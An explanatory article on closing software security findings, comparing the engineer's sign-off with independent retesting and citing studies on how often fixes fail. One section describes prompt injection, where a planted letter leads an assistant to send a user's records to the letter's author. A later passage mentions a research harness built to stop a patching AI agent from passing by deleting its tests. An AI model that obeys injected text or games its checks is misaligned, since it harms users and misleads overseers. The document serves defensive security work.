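# Independent verification of security fixes: why a red-team retest, not the engineer's sign-off, closes a finding

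## What does it mean to close a security finding?

A security finding is a recorded weakness in a system, with evidence that an attacker can exploit it. Closing the finding means recording the weakness as resolved. In independent verification, someone other than the person who made the fix attacks the repaired system before the system's owner closes the finding. Organisations keep findings in a tracker, a database that gives each one an owner and a status. Managers, auditors and customers usually see the status but not the code, so they rely heavily on the word "closed", which different organisations use to mean different things.

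Findings come from several kinds of test. In a penetration test, testers attack an agreed system for an agreed time and report the exploitable weaknesses they find. The *red team* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a group authorized to emulate an attacker to show the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. The term is commonly used more loosely for any people or automated systems that attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Findings also come from automated scanners and from outside researchers whom a company pays for each valid report.

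### One finding, from report to repair

Take an invented web service that stores personal records. A tester with an ordinary account asks for a record by its number, at the address that displays records, and gets back a stranger's. The service checked that she had logged in. It never checked that the record was hers. She repeats the request, saves the result and writes it up. Her demonstration is the proof of concept, the attack that comes with a finding and shows that the weakness is real. SpecterOps' *From Findings to Fixes* (2026) makes the case for insisting on one: a theoretical weakness that nobody has exploited is harder to rank against everything else waiting for repair. (SpecterOps sells red-team engagements, but the point holds for any tester.)

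The tester does not know that the service's search page and export function fetch records the same way the display page does, with the same check missing. The root cause, the underlying fault that makes the attack possible, is code that returns a record without checking who owns it. The display page, the search page and the export function are three routes to that fault, and an attack that takes a different route to it is a variant.

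How the engineer fixes the flaw now depends a lot on how she words the finding. SpecterOps distinguishes surface-level findings, which describe what the testers did, from root-cause findings, which explain why it was possible. Here, the surface-level finding would be "a user can read another user's record at this address", and the root-cause finding would be "the service does not check ownership when it fetches a record". An engineer can resolve the surface-level finding with one line on one page and still leave the other two routes open.

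Some organisations try to enforce the second version. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, requires staff to identify the root cause of a weakness before adding it to the agency's formal list of repairs, and to group similar weaknesses in a single entry. That would put search and export in the same finding, if somebody thinks to check them.

The next step is to rate the finding's severity, which sets the deadline. CMS allows 15 days for a critical weakness, 30 for a high one, 90 for a moderate one and 365 for a low one, counted from the day it was identified. FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, uses a finer scale. Under its *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), a provider must judge how badly exploitation would hurt its government customers, whether an attack can come from the internet, and whether it would be likely to succeed.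 If the records service held data for several agencies and the flaw exposed most of it, the finding would get the top impact rating. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) then asks for action within four days at the two lower levels of certification, and within twelve hours at the highest.

FedRAMP asks providers to reduce a finding to a lower rating, so a provider can meet the deadline with the flaw still in the code.

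The finding then goes to the engineer responsible for the display page. He adds an ownership check to the page, a colleague reviews the change, he merges it into the shared code, and the new version reaches the live servers some days later. The tester repeats her original request and the service refuses it. If she stops there, the finding closes even though search and export still return strangers' records. Testing those two features as well would reveal the problem and send the finding back to the engineer.

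Even a complete repair may not last. If someone rewrites the display page next year and accidentally drops the check, the weakness will return, which engineers call a regression.

### The states that trackers merge

At least six statuses can apply to the records finding over time, and many trackers have fewer than six labels for them.

| State | What has happened | What a reader may believe | What remains open |
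|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in code | An engineer has merged a change | Someone wrote an ownership check | Users may still face the old version, and the check may be wrong |
| Deployed | The changed version runs on the live servers | The new check is in force on the display page | Whether it stops the attack |
| Mitigated | Something makes an attack less likely or less harmful | The service now limits how many records one account can fetch | The flaw itself, which is still there |
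| Verified | Someone attacked the repaired version and failed | The attacks they tried do not work on that version | The attacks nobody tried, perhaps search and export |
| Risk accepted | Someone with authority chose to live with the flaw | The owner knows about it | Any user can still read any record |
| Closed | Someone ended work on the entry | Nobody plans to do more | Which of the other five states is the reason |

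Open-source projects document these steps in public, and their documentation shows that a report can be closed without going through all of them. *Bug report Life Cycle*, from the storage software project Gluster, has separate statuses for a merged change, a package that people can install and test, and a fix that a tester or the original reporter has confirmed. But Gluster uses one closed status whether a fix has shipped, a developer has merged a fix for the next release, the maintainers would refuse any fix, or an acceptable workaround exists.

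WebKit's *Bug Life Cycle* puts the steps in a different order. A bug in the browser engine becomes "fixed" when someone commits the patch, "verified" when someone builds that code and finds the problem gone, and "closed" only after a public release contains the fix. A verified bug may therefore still be present in every user's copy.

"Verified" can also have opposite meanings in different trackers. For WebKit, a verified bug is one that no longer occurs. DefectDojo's *Finding Status Definitions*, written for a tracker that collects scanner results, defines a verified finding as one that the team has confirmed to exist. A customer who saw "verified" beside the records finding couldn't tell whether strangers could still open her file unless she knew which tracker she was reading.

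"Mitigated" can be just as misleading. DefectDojo's *Introduction to Findings* uses it for an issue that the team has resolved. FedRAMP expressly distinguishes mitigation from remediation, and FedRAMP (2026) defines three grades. A partially mitigated vulnerability carries less risk than before, but an attacker might still exploit it. A fully mitigated one carries negligible risk, but tests still detect it. A remediated one is gone, or at least neutralised, and tests no longer detect it. For the records service, a cap on requests per account would be partial mitigation, and an ownership check on all three routes would be remediation.

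FedRAMP's distinction seems right to keep, because a mitigation can disappear while the flaw remains. For example, if someone raises the cap for a large customer, the old exposure returns.

Risk acceptance deserves a state of its own for a similar reason. At CMS a senior official has to approve it, and staff must review the decision at least once a year. Under FedRAMP's rules, which become mandatory on 7 December 2026, a provider must label as accepted any flaw it has not fully mitigated or remediated within 192 days of evaluating it. Both arrangements keep the flaw visible, but some trackers make it easier to overlook. DefectDojo counts accepted risks among its closed findings, together with false alarms and findings still under review. HackerOne runs bug-bounty programmes and penetration tests, and its *Report States* lists a closed state named "Informative", which customers often use to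 imply that they accept the risk. A count of closed findings in either system can therefore mix repaired flaws with accepted ones.

### Two rules for closing

Under one rule, a finding is closed when the engineer signs off, meaning that the person or team that made the fix states that it works. Mozilla's *Bugzilla Training/Tutorial* describes a similar rule for Firefox. A bug counts as resolved and fixed once a reviewed patch has landed in the main code, and only some of those bugs go on to a verified state. Without verification, the evidence for a fix is the change itself, the reviewer's approval, and any automated tests that came with the patch.

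This evidence is useful and takes little effort to collect, but all of it concerns the change. For the records service, it would show an ownership check on the display page, a colleague's approval, and a test in which the page refuses a request for someone else's record. All of this would be accurate, even though the export function would still give users other people's files.

Under the other rule, a finding closes only after an independent retest, meaning a new attack on the repaired system by someone who neither made the fix nor reports to those who did. CMS applies this rule to penetration-test findings, which the test team closes after retesting them. For most other weaknesses, the system's security officer closes those rated low or moderate, subject to spot audits, and a separate risk adviser closes those rated high or critical. Two CMS entries marked "completed" may therefore rest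 on quite different evidence.

A retest leaves a record of an attempt to break in. When a bug-bounty customer requests one, HackerOne invites the researcher who filed the original report, for a fee of at least $50. It asks whether she can still reproduce the problem and how she tried, and requests any supporting attachments. For penetration tests, HackerOne's *Retesting Pentests* also describes an exportable, timestamped history of each finding. In its sample timeline of four findings, three fixes pass and the fourth needs three retest requests before the testers confirm it. The timeline is illustrative and doesn't show how often real fixes fail, but under a sign-off rule the fourth finding would have closed after the first attempted fix.

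HackerOne's rule is weaker than CMS's in one respect, because the customer makes the final decision. Even after the tester confirms a fix, the report stays open until the customer approves the result. The University of Delaware's *Bugzilla* page sets a simpler rule, requiring the person who opened a report to close it, to satisfy the university's auditors. This separates fixing from closing only when the engineer who made the fix did not open the report.

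Retests differ greatly in what they can catch. Maddie Stone, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, provides useful terms for describing these differences in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*. She calls a patch complete if it is both correct and comprehensive. A correct patch no longer allows any exploitation of the vulnerability, and a comprehensive patch applies the fix everywhere it is needed, including to variants.

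Microsoft's first patch for CVE-2019-1367, an Internet Explorer flaw that attackers were already exploiting, was incorrect. Stone reports that the original proof of concept still worked after the patch, and Microsoft had to issue another in November 2019. Anyone who reran the proof of concept would have caught the failure.

The records service has the other problem, a fix that works at the address in the report but misses the variants. Stone writes that vendors often block only the path used in the proof of concept without fixing the whole vulnerability. Rerunning the proof of concept cannot reveal this problem, so the tester could truthfully answer on HackerOne's form that she can no longer reproduce the report. HackerOne offers a separate code review that can help customers judge whether a fault is isolated or systemic, but they have to ask for it.

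Trackers differ in how they handle the leak through search if someone discovers it later. Gluster lets staff move a wrongly closed report back to an earlier status. HackerOne leaves the old report resolved and requires a new one that references it for any bypass or regression. HackerOne's method keeps a tidy history of each submission, but the records service would show two resolved findings and no reopened one, so counting reopened reports would underestimate how often fixes fail.

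A finding can also close without anyone deciding to close it. If a team imports a new scan into DefectDojo and an earlier finding is absent from it, DefectDojo closes that finding. This is sensible when the scanner made the same check and found nothing. But a scanner that failed to log in to the records service would also find nothing, and the finding would close even though the check had not been repeated.

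### When the system contains an AI model

Suppose the records service starts using an image classifier to check new users' identity documents. Someone could fool it with an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. This might be a scan of a forged card, with changes too faint for a person to notice, that the classifier accepts as genuine. The classifier may still judge almost every ordinary scan correctly, so measuring its accuracy on those scans would not reveal the weakness.

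Suppose the service then adds an assistant built on a language model that its developers have trained to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give help that its safeguards should block. The safeguards are everything that blocks misuse of the model once it is in service: its training, the classifiers and monitors around it, and the rules on accounts. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across many prohibited requests, which makes it a far more serious finding than a jailbreak that works for only one.

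The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection. Somebody hides instructions in something the assistant will read, such as a letter in the user's file, and the assistant follows them against the user's or operator's wishes. It might then send the user's records to whoever wrote the letter. Every ownership check in the service could still be working, since the assistant has the user's permission to read those records.

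An engineer can eliminate a missing ownership check by adding it at a point that every request for a record must pass through. Nobody can point to the equivalent line in a trained model, and a fix there usually lowers the share of attacks that succeed. Calling an AI failure "fixed" is therefore a claim about a rate, measured against the attacks that somebody thought to try.

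## How often do security fixes fail?

A company could measure how often its security fixes fail by having an independent tester attack every repaired system again and calculating the share of repairs the tester gets past. That failure rate would help people choose between sign-off and retesting, but the main public datasets instead count flaws that attackers exploited, database entries that list more than one patch, or bugs that researchers sold. The resulting percentages range from about 3% to 50%, largely because they are shares of different things.

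### Flaws that attackers came back to

The best-known figures come from Google's counts of zero-days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day as a flaw that someone maliciously exploits before a patch is publicly available. Since mid-2014, Google has kept a list of zero-days that were detected in use and disclosed. The list has 24 for 2020, and Stone found that six of them, a quarter, were closely related to already public flaws.

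Some of the six were near copies of earlier flaws. One, in the Windows component that lets 32-bit programs print, differed from a flaw exploited the year before in little more than the type of message the attacker sent. Another was in FreeType, a library for displaying fonts. Its developers had patched a function in 2014 by checking an image's size, but they put the check too late in the code, and in 2020 attackers overflowed the same function in a different way. Checking the size earlier in the code would have stopped both attacks.

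Other cases are weaker. The Safari flaw resembled one reported to Microsoft in 2014, because both companies had copied the same Adobe font code more than 20 years ago. Stone isn't sure that anyone should have expected Apple to pick up Microsoft's fix. She also doubts that attackers ever exploited the Firefox flaw, which she kept on the list because Mozilla said in its advisory that they had. Removing the Firefox case and no longer counting the Safari one as a repeat would lower the share from a quarter to four out of 23, or 17%.

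Stone separately listed three exploited flaws that vendors had failed to fix properly. Two of them, in Internet Explorer and Windows printing, were already among the six, so the combined total is at most seven, or 29% of the year's zero-days. Dark Reading's *Patch Imperfect* (2021) counted those two twice and reported that more than a third were variants or badly patched.

The remaining one was in Chrome, and it took several attempts to repair. Two outside researchers reported it, and Google patched it in November 2019. Three months later, Sergei Glazunov of Project Zero discovered that attackers had been using the flaw, so he examined the patch more closely and found that it missed some ways to trigger the flaw. An attacker needed to change only a couple of lines to revive the exploit. Google's next patch was more cautious but introduced a new vulnerability.

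The Windows printing flaw also needed a second patch. Microsoft's first patch, in June 2020, changed how an attacker would trigger the flaw but left the cause in place. Project Zero sent Microsoft a working demonstration in September, and Microsoft released a more complete patch in January 2021.

The share was higher in 2022. Stone (2022) counted 18 zero-days up to 15 June and found that at least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. She thought more comprehensive patching and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the 18. For the full year, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports that 17 of 41 zero-days, or 41%, were variants. Eight of the 17 were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2020 or 2021.

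Google offers four possible reasons for the rise since 2020. Defenders may have become better at recognising variants, or better at catching the exploits that use them; attackers may be using more variants; or vendors may be fixing flaws less thoroughly. Google guesses that the cause is a combination of these. Only the last reason concerns the quality of fixes, so the figures don't by themselves show that fixes have become worse.

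The totals also change from one review to the next. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) counted 58 zero-days for 2021. Google's next review raised the 2021 total to 69, and *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) put it at 106. A share calculated from the original list could be quite different if calculated from the longer one. Stone attributes most of the increase from 2020 to 2021 to better detection and disclosure. Twelve of the 58 would have been missing if Apple and Google's Android team hadn't started to mark exploited flaws in their security advisories.

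### Fixes that worked and then stopped working

Some of the 17 variants in 2022 were flaws that had once been completely fixed. Stone (2022) traced a Safari flaw to 2013, when WebKit's developers closed every route to it, including routes that the original report didn't mention, and added an automated test. In December 2016 a developer tidying the code removed the protection on one route, in a commit that touched 95 files. Stone thinks it is unreasonable to expect a reviewer to understand the security implications of every line in a change that large. The flaw stayed in the code for five years, until Apple fixed it again in January 2022, after attackers had exploited it as a zero-day.

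Stone ran the 2013 test on the vulnerable version, but it didn't trigger a crash because it used a different route from the one that had reopened.

Google's list marks one other variant as a regression, a Windows flaw nicknamed PetitPotam. Without these two, the count for 2022 falls to 15 of 41, or 37%, which is the better figure for judging how often vendors get a repair wrong. But the owner of a system would probably want regressions in the count, since a regression reopens a finding that the tracker shows as closed. An independent retest in 2013 would have correctly passed the Safari fix.

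A working fix can also fail to reach users. In July 2022 a researcher told Google's Android team about a flaw in a graphics driver made by the chip designer ARM. The Android team labelled it "Won't Fix" because they considered it specific to certain devices, and passed it to ARM, which released a repaired driver in October. In November, Google found attackers using the flaw. Android included the fix in April 2023, six months after ARM released it.

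Google admits it has no settled rule on whether to count such cases as zero-days. They affect a phone's owner the same way a failed fix does, though they aren't failed fixes in the usual sense.

### What patch records show

Vulnerability databases allow a much broader count because they include flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. Each publicly catalogued flaw gets a CVE number, and the US National Vulnerability Database often links to the patch. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) examined CVEs published up to May 2025 that had a link to an open-source code change labelled as a patch. Of these 25,113 CVEs, 1,646 (6.6%) had more than one patch.

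A second patch doesn't always mean that the first one failed. Three security researchers independently sorted all 1,646 multi-patch records by cause, then resolved their disagreements. In about half of the records (830), developers had applied the fix to another version of the software or to a related project. ImageMagick, an image-processing program, has one multi-patch record for every 3.2 fixes, compared with one for every 17.8 in Linux, apparently because ImageMagick's developers maintain several versions at once. In another 128 records, the additional change was a changelog, a test case or other supporting material.

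In 641 of the 25,113 records, the first fix was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a new bug. Because a record can belong to more than one category, the two groups together make up between 2.6% and 3.0% of the total.

Qi and colleagues give an example of each from Linux. In one, a developer added a check that rejected any count above a maximum, but the code could treat some very large counts as negative numbers, which passed the check. The correction came 18 days later. In the other, a developer added a check on the names of network devices but misunderstood the checking function's return value. The kernel then rejected most valid names, which was itself a denial-of-service flaw.

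A project's founders, core developers or early collaborators wrote nearly all of the first patches that introduced a new vulnerability, so inexperience doesn't explain those failures.

Developers corrected most incomplete fixes quickly, committing the last patch within a day of the first in 336 (65%) of the 518 cases with a recorded interval. Another 37 took more than a month, including four that took more than 360 days. When developers corrected a patch on the same day, few users are likely to have installed the faulty version, and probably nobody had closed a finding because of it. Fixes that introduced bugs took longer to correct, and half of those with a recorded interval took more than a day.

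Still, 3% is better treated as a minimum. A failed fix is counted only if someone notices the failure and adds the later patch to the same record, and people don't always maintain these records. When a user pointed out that the entry for a flaw in the text editor Vim linked to the wrong patch, the developer confirmed the mistake, said "I don't care much about the bookkeeping," and left it uncorrected.

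The rules for assigning CVE numbers also affect the count. Qi and colleagues found no CVE issued after 2020 in which the first patch had introduced a new vulnerability. They note that this change coincided with stricter rules on when a flaw should get its own number. If a faulty fix gets a new number, the database shows two flaws with one patch each, and a count of records with multiple patches leaves out the failure.

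Software can also miss failed fixes. Qi and colleagues tested seven machine-learning models built or adapted to detect vulnerable code, using code from before and after the final patch. The best was right 48.9% of the time. The models often gave the original, half-repaired and fully repaired versions the same label, since a security patch usually changes only a small part of a function. The researchers left out large language models, which might have seen the public records during training, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest tools available in 2026.

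### Failures in the Linux kernel

In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for failed security fixes in the Linux kernel. They searched 17 bug trackers, mailing lists and databases for descriptions containing "incomplete" or "incorrect", checked the results by hand, and found 26 cases covering 52 CVEs. In 11 cases the first fix left part of the flaw in place, and in the other 15 it repaired the flaw wrongly or introduced a new one. They finished the work in August 2022, so it doesn't cover the last four years.

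The search could find a failed fix only if someone had noticed the failure and described it in one of those two words. Dividing the 26 failures it found by the paper's figure of more than 2,650 known kernel flaws would give a failure rate of about 1%, but that leaves out any failures the search missed. Liu and colleagues found two of these when they compared the fixes for 1,615 kernel CVEs, looking for cases where developers had repaired some similar pieces of code but not others.

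In one of these, the maintainers had already corrected the missed code without assigning a CVE number. In the other, the flaw remained. Developers had fixed a memory-mapping flaw in the code for a dozen processor families in 2017. The following year, other developers reused existing code to add support for the NDS32 family but didn't include the fix.

Liu and colleagues identify three common causes of failed fixes. Developers sometimes treated the symptom of a crash and misunderstood its cause. Others found the real fault but overlooked it in similar code, as when one fix covered several file systems but missed tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. Some introduced a new mistake while making the repair. In the slowest case, a developer initialised the wrong field because of a spelling error, and nobody corrected the resulting leak for 1,564 days.

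Most of the kernel failures took 50 to 200 days to discover, far longer than those in the multi-patch records. The difference probably comes from how the researchers found their cases. A mistake that a developer corrects the same day rarely gets its own CVE or a public discussion of what went wrong, so the kernel search would tend to miss it.

Liu and colleagues also see a gradual decline in failed fixes since 2010, but the evidence is thin because there are only 26 cases and some failures stayed hidden for years.

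Qi and colleagues cite a much higher overall figure from an earlier study, Frank Li and Vern Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), which found that 12% of all security fixes were incomplete. Because this is a share of fixes, it measures how often they fail more directly than a share of zero-days does. However, Qi and colleagues report that the study's analysis of multi-patch fixes covered only 100 samples. If the 12% comes from a sample of that size, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%.

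*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Zuoning Yin and colleagues, 2011), which is often cited on this question, examined fixes to operating systems. According to Liu and colleagues, it analysed security bugs together with ordinary ones, so it doesn't give a separate failure rate for security fixes.

### Bugs that researchers sell

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), run by the security company Trend Micro, buys details of flaws from independent researchers and passes them to the vendors. In *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, Gorenc (2022) announced that ZDI would shorten its usual 120-day disclosure deadline to 30, 60 or 90 days when a vendor's earlier patch had failed, depending on the severity of the bug and how much protection that patch gave. He wrote that patch quality had declined over the previous few years but gave no figures.

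His colleague Dustin Childs said that 10% to 20% of the bugs ZDI was buying resulted from incomplete or inadequate patches, Duo reported. ZDI expected to make about 1,700 disclosures that year. If the same share applied to those disclosures, 170 to 340 of them would involve bugs left by such patches.

ZDI is well placed to see failed patches, but Childs was describing a share of its purchases, which depend on where researchers choose to look. In TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative seeing an increase in failed patches*, Gorenc explains that a change in the code shows researchers where a bug was, and that some offer ZDI a way around a patch within hours of its release. If more researchers looked for these bypasses, the percentage would rise even if vendors' patches were no worse than before.

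Failed patches may also make customers slower to install later ones. Childs gives the example of PrintNightmare, a Windows flaw. Attackers could easily get around its patch, which also stopped many printers from working. A year later, he was still seeing administrators say they didn't trust Microsoft's updates not to break their printers.

### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

| Source | Numerator | Denominator | Share |
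|---|---|---|---|
| Stone, 2020 | Zero-days closely related to earlier public flaws | 24 detected zero-days | 25% |
| Stone, to 15 June 2022 | Variants of previously patched flaws | 18 detected zero-days | At least 50% |
| Google, all of 2022 | Variants of previously reported flaws | 41 detected zero-days | 41% |
| Qi and colleagues | CVEs whose first fix was incomplete or introduced a bug | 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches | 2.6% to 3.0% |
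| Childs, in Duo | Bugs resulting from faulty patches | Bugs that ZDI buys | 10% to 20% |

Three of these rows are shares of exploited flaws, and such a share can stay the same while the failure rate of fixes changes tenfold. Suppose a vendor ships 1,000 security fixes in a year and 20 fail. Attackers exploit 10 of the failures, along with 15 flaws unrelated to earlier ones. Failed fixes then account for 10 of the 25 exploited flaws, or 40%, although only 2% of the fixes failed. If 200 fixes fail instead and attackers still exploit only 10 of them, their share of exploited flaws is still 40%, but the failure rate is 20%.

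Attackers also favor variants because they can often reuse most of an earlier exploit, as one group did with four Internet Explorer flaws in succession. This pushes the share of variants among zero-days above the share of fixes that fail. The patch records understate the failure rate, because they leave out failures that nobody noticed and those that got their own CVE number. An average of the two kinds of estimate would depend mostly on how many studies of each kind it included.

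The zero-day figures are still relevant to someone deciding whether to close a finding. They show that attackers return to repaired flaws, sometimes within a year, and a failed fix that an attacker exploits matters far more than one that a developer corrects the same afternoon. But they don't give the probability that a particular fix has failed.

An organisation that retests its own findings can get closer to that number by dividing the fixes that failed their first retest by the total retested. It would also need to record what the testers tried, because a partial repair like the one to the records service passes if they only repeat the original request.

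## Why is the engineer who wrote a fix a weak judge of it?

The engineer who repaired the display page in the records service tested his fix before signing off. He requested someone else's record, and the page did not show it. He was honest and competent, but the search page and export function still leaked records. Several causes make engineers likely to miss such gaps in their own fixes, and bringing in a second tester removes only some of them.

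### The test comes from the same theory as the fix

An engineer bases the fix and his tests of it on the same theory of what went wrong, so a mistake in the theory affects both. If he believes that the display page lacks a check, all his tests will be requests to that page.

The Chrome flaw that took Google several attempts to repair is an example. It arose when a loop counter in a script stopped being a valid number, and Google's developers added a check for that case. Stone explains that they assumed the counter's starting value and step size determined whether this happened. But a script can change the step while the loop is running. An engineer who hadn't thought of that could have tested hundreds of starting values and steps, and the patch would have passed every time.

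*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller mistake that lasted much longer. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives, and a malicious file name could make it write outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 its developers added a check that the file's path began with the folder's path. The check compared the paths as plain text, so it also accepted files in a neighbouring folder whose name began with the chosen folder's name. The developers had understood the weakness and put the check in the right place, but they took more than nine years to correct the comparison.

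Sometimes the engineer's diagnosis is wrong. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, reports that programmers can misidentify the cause of a failure because they pay more attention to evidence for what they already believe. A wrong diagnosis makes a fix less likely to work, at least when an AI model writes it. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports a test in which 65% of AI-written patches succeeded when the model had correct guidance, and 15.2% when the guidance was incorrect.

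### Replaying the proof of concept

Rerunning the attack that came with the finding is the obvious way to test a fix, but it misses variants of that attack. The test can also pass by coincidence, according to *PoCo* (2025), which covers a tool that writes demonstration attacks on blockchain programs. If the attack takes two steps and the patch happens to remove the first, the demonstration stops working even though the flaw is still there.

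Judging patches by the proof of concept alone inflates their success rate by an average factor of 1.83, according to Daniel Vaughan's summary of *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI-written patches. At that ratio, a system that fixed 30% of flaws would appear to fix 55%.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested two AI agents on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. The first agent writes a proof-of-concept attack, and the second patches the program until that attack fails. The first agent then looks for another way to exploit the same weakness in the patched program. It found one in 41 of the 101 runs, so a process that stopped at the first blocked attack would have accepted 41 faulty patches. Four runs were still producing new attacks at the four-round limit.

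The researchers didn't check automatically that each new attack was truly different from the last, so they treat 41% as an upper limit. The rate is for patches by one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and is weak evidence of how often human engineers fail. With three other models, the rate ranged from 31% to 47%.

The more useful result comes from a separate set of attacks, which people had written and the agents never saw. The researchers scored patches against these after each stage:

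| How the agent made the patch | Blocked, of attacks that the official fix stops | Blocked, of attacks that the official fix misses |
|---|---|---|
| From a description of the flaw | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| With a proof of concept to block | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| After further attacks and repairs | 84.7% | 62.5% |

The gains from having a proof of concept to block were small enough to be due to chance. They would have been larger if the researchers had not counted the system's failures to produce an acceptable patch as zeros. The gains from attacking the patch were statistically significant on both measures.

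In one case the proof of concept made the patch worse. The agent that received it repaired only the route it demonstrated, while an agent working only from the description repaired several. The attacking agent then found no bypass for the narrower patch, so nothing prompted a wider repair. A human engineer given a detailed demonstration and a vague account of the cause could easily make the same mistake.

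### Four flaws in Internet Explorer

Microsoft's repairs to JScript, the old scripting engine in Internet Explorer, went wrong in more than one of these ways. JScript's garbage collector frees memory that a script no longer needs. To do this safely, it has to track every variable that still points to an object. It missed some, so it could free memory a script was still using. One group of attackers exploited four flaws of this kind, using the same method each time.

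Stone gives the code that triggers each flaw but not the code of Microsoft's patches, so what each patch left unfixed is inferred from the attacks that still worked.

| Flaw | Variable that the garbage collector missed | What the patch left |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-8653, December 2018 | The special variable "this", during one kind of callback | The same fault in a function's list of arguments |
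| CVE-2019-1367, September 2019 | The list of arguments, while sorting | The reported attack itself, and a variant that used a different callback |
| CVE-2019-1429, November 2019 | The list of arguments, in both of those callbacks | The same fault when a script used an argument's name |
| CVE-2020-0674, January 2020 | Named arguments, while sorting | The same fault in a temporary piece of text |

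(A callback is a function that the engine runs partway through another operation, such as sorting a list.)

Each patch needed a different test to show that it was incomplete. Rerunning the original proof of concept would have been enough for the September 2019 patch. After the November patch, a tester would have had to refer to the same argument by name instead of by its place in the list. After the January patch, she would have had to look beyond arguments for anything else the garbage collector missed. Microsoft patched that last flaw, CVE-2020-0968, in April 2020.

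For the November patch, Microsoft's engineers evidently did look for variants. They found the same fault in a second callback and fixed it there. But they apparently didn't check other kinds of variable in the callback they already knew about, and the next attack used one of those. The public record doesn't show whether they misunderstood the fault or ran out of time.

### What people choose to test

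Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief. In software testing it appears as positive test bias, a preference for tests that should pass if the program works as described. Several experiments in the early 1990s measured this preference.

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two studies of what people with different levels of expertise chose to test when given a program and its specification. Participants mostly tested the functions that the specification described. More expertise and a fuller specification only partly reduced this bias.

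In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification, and whether the program contained errors. They found positive test bias in every condition. In a second study, they had testers talk aloud while working and concluded that the specification shaped what the testers thought to check.

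In the 1993 conference paper *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues report that testers ran about four times as many tests meant to show that a program worked as tests that challenged it. When skilled computer scientists had no specification, they invented one and tested against it, with the same bias.

These experiments are old, and the two 1994 papers used senior undergraduates and graduate students to represent advanced testers. But a more recent survey, *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing* by Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm, is roughly consistent with them. It asked 60 practitioners what share of their tests were negative, meaning tests of input or behaviour outside the normal case. Thirty-five put it at a quarter or less, and another eight didn't know. Although 87% called bias a concern in testing, only 70% thought it influenced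 their own judgments.

With a security fix, the finding serves as the specification. If the finding is that the display page reveals other people's records, the natural test is to check that the page no longer does. Running the proof of concept is another positive test, even though it feels like an attack, because the engineer expects it to fail.

The experiments don't show that engineers judge their own fixes with more bias than other people would. Participants tested functions in general, and nobody compared how they treated their own security fixes with how they treated someone else's. An outside tester who is given a finding and asked to "please confirm fixed" may well behave the same way. It helps to ask the tester to find a way past the fix instead.

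### Deadlines and closure targets

An engineer who looks for other ways to exploit the same flaw may find some, which would add work without extending the deadline. Signing off meets the deadline, and if someone finds another one next year, it will probably be filed as a new ticket with a new deadline.

In MIT Technology Review's *Google says it's too easy for hackers to find new security flaws*, Stone suggests that most security teams have limited time and, with the wrong incentives, check only the specific flaw in front of them. John Simpson, a researcher at Trend Micro, says the worst result he had seen was a vendor fixing one line of code and leaving the same type of flaw on the next.

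An anonymous commenter on Schneier on Security's *On Vulnerability-Adjacent Vulnerabilities* (2021) says that companies rate some engineers by how many tickets they close, which encourages those engineers to leave similar flaws alone because they will make easy tickets later. Nobody can verify this anecdote, but the incentive would exist at any company that rated engineers this way.

The evidence that deadlines cause failed fixes is mostly testimony, and it doesn't show how many they cause. Testers have incentives too, since one who earns a fee for each bypass has a reason to report trivial ones. Iranmanesh and colleagues designed their system to guard against bad incentives on both sides. It undoes any change the patching agent makes to the stored attacks, so that agent can't pass by deleting the test. It also undoes any change the attacking agent makes to the program, which prevents it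 from winning by weakening the code.

### The code and the running system

An engineer usually tests the version he has just changed, on his own machine or a test server, but customers use the version on the live servers. If the records service ran on four servers and one missed the update, about a quarter of requests would still reach the old code, even though the engineer's tests all passed. Android's delay in shipping the ARM driver fix was a similar problem on a larger scale.

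Testing the wrong thing can also make an attack appear to fail. The program may not have started, or the test may have run out of time. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore classify each attack as successful, blocked by the program, or inconclusive. They warn that counting inconclusive runs as blocked would give credit for broken tests and out-of-date copies of the program.

A tester who attacks the live service from outside will notice a server that missed the update, if her requests happen to reach it. But she can misread a broken test as easily as the engineer can.

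### Building and attacking

An engineer has to make a feature work for everyone who uses it as intended, while an attacker needs only one case the engineer forgot. These tasks reward different habits, so someone who is good at building software may not be good at breaking it. The patch records showed that even core developers can introduce a new vulnerability while fixing an old one.

That doesn't prove that attackers would have done better, because core developers may also write most of the difficult patches. The same model wrote the 41 bypassed patches and broke them, so a lack of knowledge or ability can't fully explain the gaps it left. The main change was in its instructions, which went from repairing the program to finding a way past the repair.

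An engineer who spent an afternoon seriously trying to break his own fix would probably catch some failures he now misses. But he would still be working from his own theory of the flaw, and any failure he found would mean more work for him.

### An illustrative calculation

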